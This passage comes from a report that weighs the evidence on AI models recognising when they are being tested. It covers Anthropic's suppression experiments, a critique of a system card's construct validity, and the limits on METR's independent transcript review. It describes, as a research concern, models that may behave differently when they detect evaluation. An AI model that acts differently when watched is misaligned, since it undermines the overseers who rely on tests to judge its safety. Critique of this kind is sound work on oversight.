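Most of these findings come from the companies that built the models, and those companies choose which experiments to run and which examples to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the suppression experiments without the weights. Anthropic's methods also changed between system cards, so a larger effect in a newer model may be due to a different set of directions or a stronger intervention. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

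METR's investigation was more independent, since METR took no payment and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI defined the investigation's scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when drafting and editing the report.

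Independent researchers can suppress open models' recognition that they are being tested, and anyone can check the result. That would show whether the method works in general, but only Anthropic can measure how strong the effect is in Claude unless it gives others access to the model's activations.
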